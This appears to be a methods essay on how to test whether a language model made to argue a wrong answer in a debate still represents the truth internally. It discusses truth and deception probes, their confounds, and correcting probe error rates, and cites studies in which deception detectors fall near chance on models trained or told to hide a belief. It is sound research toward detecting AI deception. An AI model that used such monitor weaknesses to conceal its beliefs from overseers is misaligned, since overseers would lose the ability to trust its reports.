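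Repeating the game shows why the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the model picks its most probable next word until the final question, so that every run is identical up to that point, and then samples its answer at random. It might say 7 in one run and 3 in another. Because the runs were identical before the answer, the model can't have already committed to 7 in one and 3 in the other. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice, or a later explanation for it, as evidence that the choice or reason already existed. Getting the same answer every time without random sampling wouldn't show an earlier commitment either, because the answer would still come from the model's state after the question.

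Shkolnikov directs this criticism at a study by Luo and colleagues, who asked a model at different turns of a guessing game which secret it had chosen. The answers drifted, which they interpreted as a change in the model's belief. But the model could equally have had no earlier belief to change, and the answers could have drifted because different conversations lead it to favour different answers.

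The objection is weaker for facts than for secret numbers. A model has no secret number until something makes it produce one, but it learned that Canberra is Australia's capital long before the debate began. If it answers "Canberra" afterwards, it almost certainly had that information stored throughout, but the answer doesn't show whether the information was active while the model wrote its case for Sydney. If it answers "Sydney", the debate may have changed its belief, or it may still be arguing for the assigned answer.

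Shkolnikov allows that work on activations, including Burns and colleagues' and Mendozza and Søgaard's, can help to distinguish an internal representation from a later report. But text that a researcher adds to get a reading can affect it. One of Cooney and colleagues' probes reads the activations at the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?", so it measures the model's state after a retrospective question. Appending "The capital of Australia is Canberra." to a debate transcript causes a milder version of the same problem, because the probe measures how the model processes that sentence. Text added after the speech can't alter the activations at the speech's own words, because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones. However, a speech for Sydney may never state that the capital is Canberra, which leaves the probe without a pair of statements to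 compare.

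## What an experiment must vary before it can say a debater knew the answer

When a model is arguing for Sydney and a probe favours Canberra, the probe may be responding to the truth, to the model's own answer or to an incidental feature of the prompt. An experimenter can separate these by changing one at a time while keeping the probe and the model the same.

### One question, both assignments

The experimenter runs each debate twice, assigning the model the correct answer once and the wrong answer once. After the model's speech, they append the Canberra and Sydney statements to separate copies of the transcript and record the probe's score for each. Suppose the average scores over many questions are as follows (these numbers are invented):

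| | Model had to defend this answer | Model had to defend the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The effect of truth is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of the assignment is the average difference between the columns:

truth effect = ½[(0.9 − 0.4) + (0.6 − 0.1)] = 0.5

assignment effect = ½[(0.9 − 0.6) + (0.4 − 0.1)] = 0.3

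When the model defends the correct answer, the gap between the probe's scores for the correct and wrong answers is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When it defends the wrong answer, the gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. An experimenter who ran only the second kind of debate couldn't tell whether the probe responded weakly to truth or responded strongly but was mostly offset by the assignment. If the assignment effect were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the second gap would be −0.1, even though the probe would respond to truth just as strongly.

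The true and the false statement both follow every prompt, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. The first version of von Klinski and colleagues' role-play data allowed this, because every false reply followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the ordinary assistant prompt. They fixed it by placing both true and false replies after the persona prompt.

A mean gap of 0.2 could come from a gap of 1 on 60% of questions and −1 on the other 40%, so besides the mean, the experimenter should report how often the correct answer scores higher under each assignment. The experimenter should also fit and test the probe on both honest and deceptive contexts. Jayabahu fitted probes on both but kept their scores only for rivals, so those results don't show that the same probe also worked for allies.

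### Questions the model gets wrong

On questions that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, the truth effect of 0.5 could equally be an effect of the model's own answer. To separate the two, the experimenter adds questions on which the model firmly gives the wrong answer. Here are invented scores for those:

| | Model had to defend this answer | Model had to defend the other answer |
|---|---|---|
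| Correct answer | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The assignment effect is still 0.3, but the wrong answer now scores 0.3 higher than the correct one on average. Let t be the effect of truth and o the effect of the model's own answer. They point the same way on the first set of questions and opposite ways on the second:

t + o = 0.5  and  t − o = −0.3

So t = 0.1 and o = 0.4, and most of the apparent effect of truth came from the model's own answer. This adds an assignment to Lu's comparison of correctness with self-judgement. When the model is assigned a correct answer that differs from its own, both answers score 0.5, because the effects of truth and the assignment together offset the effect of the model's own answer.

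Researchers often discard questions that the model gets wrong when it isn't assigned a side. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five neutral answers to each question and removed the questions on which the model disagreed with the facts, because they wanted to test whether detectors could recover knowledge that the model demonstrably had. That is reasonable for their purpose, but on the remaining questions the model's own answer is also the true one, so researchers can't use them to tell which of the two a detector measures.

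The two sets of questions also need to match in how confident the model is in its answers. Questions that a model gets wrong are probably harder, and a hesitant answer could affect the score less than a confident one. Asking each question several times and in different wordings would help the experimenter choose comparable questions.

### Answer order, reading position and timing

If every prompt lists the correct answer first, any preference for the first option adds to the apparent truth effect. Khan and colleagues swapped the two answers between positions A and B in their debates, so that each debater's position was paired with each answer. Averaging readings over both orders would remove a constant preference for either position.

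The position of the reading matters too. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had a coordinator tell a model which multiple-choice letter to report, regardless of the answer the model had chosen. At the point where the model gave the letter, their method ranked the model's own choice first in 0 of 1,000 cases where the two letters were known to differ. A researcher who read only that position might have concluded that the model no longer had a view of its own.

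The experimenter should therefore append the Canberra and Sydney statements in the user's turn and in the model's turn. If Canberra scores higher than Sydney only in the user's turn, the model may still be able to assess someone else's claim, but the result is weaker evidence about the model's state while it argues for its assigned answer.

An experiment also needs readings at several points in the debate. Lampinen and colleagues found that readings reversed on the topic of a conversation but held up on general facts, so a reading that is accurate at the start may not be accurate at the end. Readings before and after each speech help separate the effect of the role from the effect of the text. Replacing a speech with unrelated text of the same length would show whether the argument changed the reading or the added text alone did. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026)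 used a similar control when measuring how far models still endorsed their earlier positions.

The model's own answer needs checking at the same points. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put ten models in a discussion of a factual question and asked each ordinary participant after every round for an answer that the others couldn't see. When three of the ten kept asserting a falsehood, the ordinary participants gave it as their private answer in 51.6% of the turns after they had heard it, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Almost none had given the false answer before the discussion began, so an experimenter who relied on that first answer would have missed that many of them later changed it.

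Qian found much more stability on 50 opinion questions. Telling models to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement they expressed, but in over 90% of comparisons the models ended with the option they had started with. One reason may be that they could see their initial answers throughout. Ni and Zou found that hiding a model's earlier answer raised how often one model gave in to others from 8% to 89% of questions, but made another model give in less often. An experiment should therefore either show debaters their neutral answers in every condition or hide them in every condition, unless it is testing the effect of seeing them.

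### Correcting a count of debaters who knew

Suppose a probe gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether each debater knew the correct answer, and says yes in 80% of debates. Some of those verdicts will be wrong. The probe's *sensitivity* is the share of debaters who knew that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share who didn't know that it correctly leaves unflagged. If k is the true share who knew, then

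flagged share = sensitivity × k + (1 − specificity) × (1 − k)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, rearrange this relation to correct estimates of how common a disease is:

k = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If, for illustration, sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.8, then k is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. The correction is this small only if those error rates still apply during a debate.

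A probe for deception might respond to playing a part, and so flag advocates who don't know the answer. That would lower its specificity. The table keeps the flagged share at 80% and the sensitivity at 0.9, and assumes 200 debates:

| Specificity in the debate | Corrected share who knew | 95% margin of error | Chance that a flagged debater knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 86% | ±8 points | 96% |
| 0.5 | 75% | ±14 points | 84% |
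| 0.3 | 50% | ±28 points | 56% |

At a specificity of 0.2, the corrected share would be zero. The margins would be even wider if they included uncertainty about the error rates.

A plain truth probe might fail in the other direction. If the assignment raises the score of the wrong answer, the probe will miss more debaters who knew the right one, which lowers its sensitivity. With specificity still at 0.8, any sensitivity below 0.8 gives a corrected share above 100%. Edwards and colleagues point out that such an impossible result means the assumed error rates don't fit the observed count. The table shows that a result between 0% and 100% doesn't establish that the assumed rates are right.

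Error rates change between settings. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of their trained detectors so that each flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. One probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on models trained to hide something. The correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it would fall from 0.70 to 0.04. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold transferred worse than the ranking. The same probe was also near chance when a system prompt told the models to hide a belief about the user's gender, so training wasn't the only cause.

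In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used language models to grade answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. On these questions, using one set of error rates for both models could give a confident estimate that the better model was worse. An experimenter who measures a probe's errors on neutral prompts and applies them to debaters also assumes that error rates from one setting hold in another.

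To measure specificity in the debate itself, the experimenter needs debaters who have the same instructions but don't know the answer. In debates about stories, the experimenter can create them by withholding the story and checking that the model's neutral answers are no better than guesses. The experimenter can then assign the model a side and count how often the probe still classifies it as knowing the answer. This takes a fair number of cases. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a correction lowered the estimated share of people with HIV from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

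### What debate research has measured so far

Debate researchers have mostly established debaters' views by asking the debaters beforehand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, were more careful than most. They repeated and reworded each question and kept only those on which the models' views stayed the same. One question was whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The prompt required a clear stance in at most 50 words and forbade neutral answers, so some of the recorded views could just be stable responses to a forced choice.

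In one format, each pair of models debated all 145 remaining questions from both sides, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, saw the arguments in both orders. The researchers then gave each model two separate ratings, one for defending its own view and one for arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings for defending their own view. The result was similar in consultancies, whether the model chose its side or was assigned it.

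The judge's opinions may explain part of this. Across the 24 judgements on each question, the judge chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, and the researchers think its prior views played a substantial role. If the debaters mostly shared those views, they would win more often when defending the side they believed, even if believing it did not improve their arguments. A cleaner comparison would use questions on which two debaters disagree, have both defend the same side, and test whether the one who holds that view wins more often.

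Letting models choose their side didn't reliably reveal their views either. When Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character conflicted with a model's view, the model often chose the judge's side, but it rarely switched without such a description. A free choice may therefore show which side seems likelier to win. The purpose given in the prompt also affects the answer.

The researchers call their measure of belief "relatively weak". They took it before the debates, without reading activations. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the study can't separate truth from the model's own view. The same team's later experiment (Carro and colleagues, 2026) did use factual claims, but its prompt told debaters, "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement." A debater's refusal to concede is therefore poor evidence about whether it was convinced.

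### The nearest experiment to a probed debater

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have read a truth probe in debaters while varying which answer they must defend. Ni and Zou come closest. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família is located?", which a model can answer only by first identifying Spain. Scripted participants then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Nobody mentioned Spain, so if Spain was readable inside the model while it answered "Rome", the model couldn't have copied the word from the conversation.

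To look for Spain, the researchers used the *Jacobian lens*, which converts activations into a ranking of the words that a model is poised to produce. They measured how often the right country, city or university came within the top 100 tokens, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated one. The table gives this difference for four situations:

| Model | Answering alone | Gave in to the others | Gave in, own earlier answer hidden | Told what to state |
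|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The first and last columns of scores come from the questions used to develop the method, and the middle two come from new questions, so small differences between the columns mean little. When its earlier answer was hidden, the model could not have recovered "Spain" by reading its own "Madrid". All four models still represented the missing step, so they could work out that step from the question while stating the majority's answer.

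The last column is the most relevant to assigned answers. When a coordinator told models what to state regardless of their beliefs, the missing step almost disappeared in three of the four, even though the models knew the facts. Ni and Zou suggest that a model told what to say doesn't need to work out its own answer. A debater might similarly argue for Sydney without thinking about Canberra at some points in its speech. At those points, it would be neither persuaded nor actively arguing against what it knows. It might still need the right answer elsewhere in a long argument, for example to anticipate the other side's case.

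The researchers also tested whether the missing step could affect the answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, adding the direction for the right country or city restored the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated one. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in the other two models. The researchers chose how strongly to add the direction after seeing the results, so this only suggests that the model uses the step to answer.

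This method could be adapted to debate by asking a model for the capital of the country where Uluru is located and assigning it the answer Wellington. Detecting "Australia" while the model argues would show that it had worked out the step leading to the correct answer. The prompt and the opponent would have to avoid mentioning Canberra, since that name alone could produce the same result.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

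A researcher could make four increasingly strong claims about a debater that argues for Sydney:

1. **The correct answer is decodable.** On new questions, one probe scores correct answers above wrong ones under both assignments and both answer orders. The prompt doesn't reveal which option is correct.

2. **The model judges that answer true.** Asked neutrally, the model consistently chooses Canberra and rejects Sydney. On other questions, where the model's own answer is wrong, the probe favours the model's answer over the correct one, including when the model has to defend the correct one.

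3. **The model believes it while arguing.** The probe favours Canberra at several points during the debate, with its error rates measured on debaters under the same instructions. Copies of the model taken at those points still choose Canberra when asked privately. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction also changes choices that the assignment doesn't dictate, such as which city to book a flight to.

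4. **The model knowingly argues against it.** The judgement that Canberra is correct is active while the model writes its case for Sydney, and it affects that case. For example, the model might avoid mentioning Parliament House, but mention it when the experimenter suppresses that judgement in its activations. Debaters who sincerely think the capital is Sydney shouldn't show the same avoidance under the same instructions. Even this evidence wouldn't show that deceiving the judge was the model's own aim, because the prompt told it to argue for Sydney.
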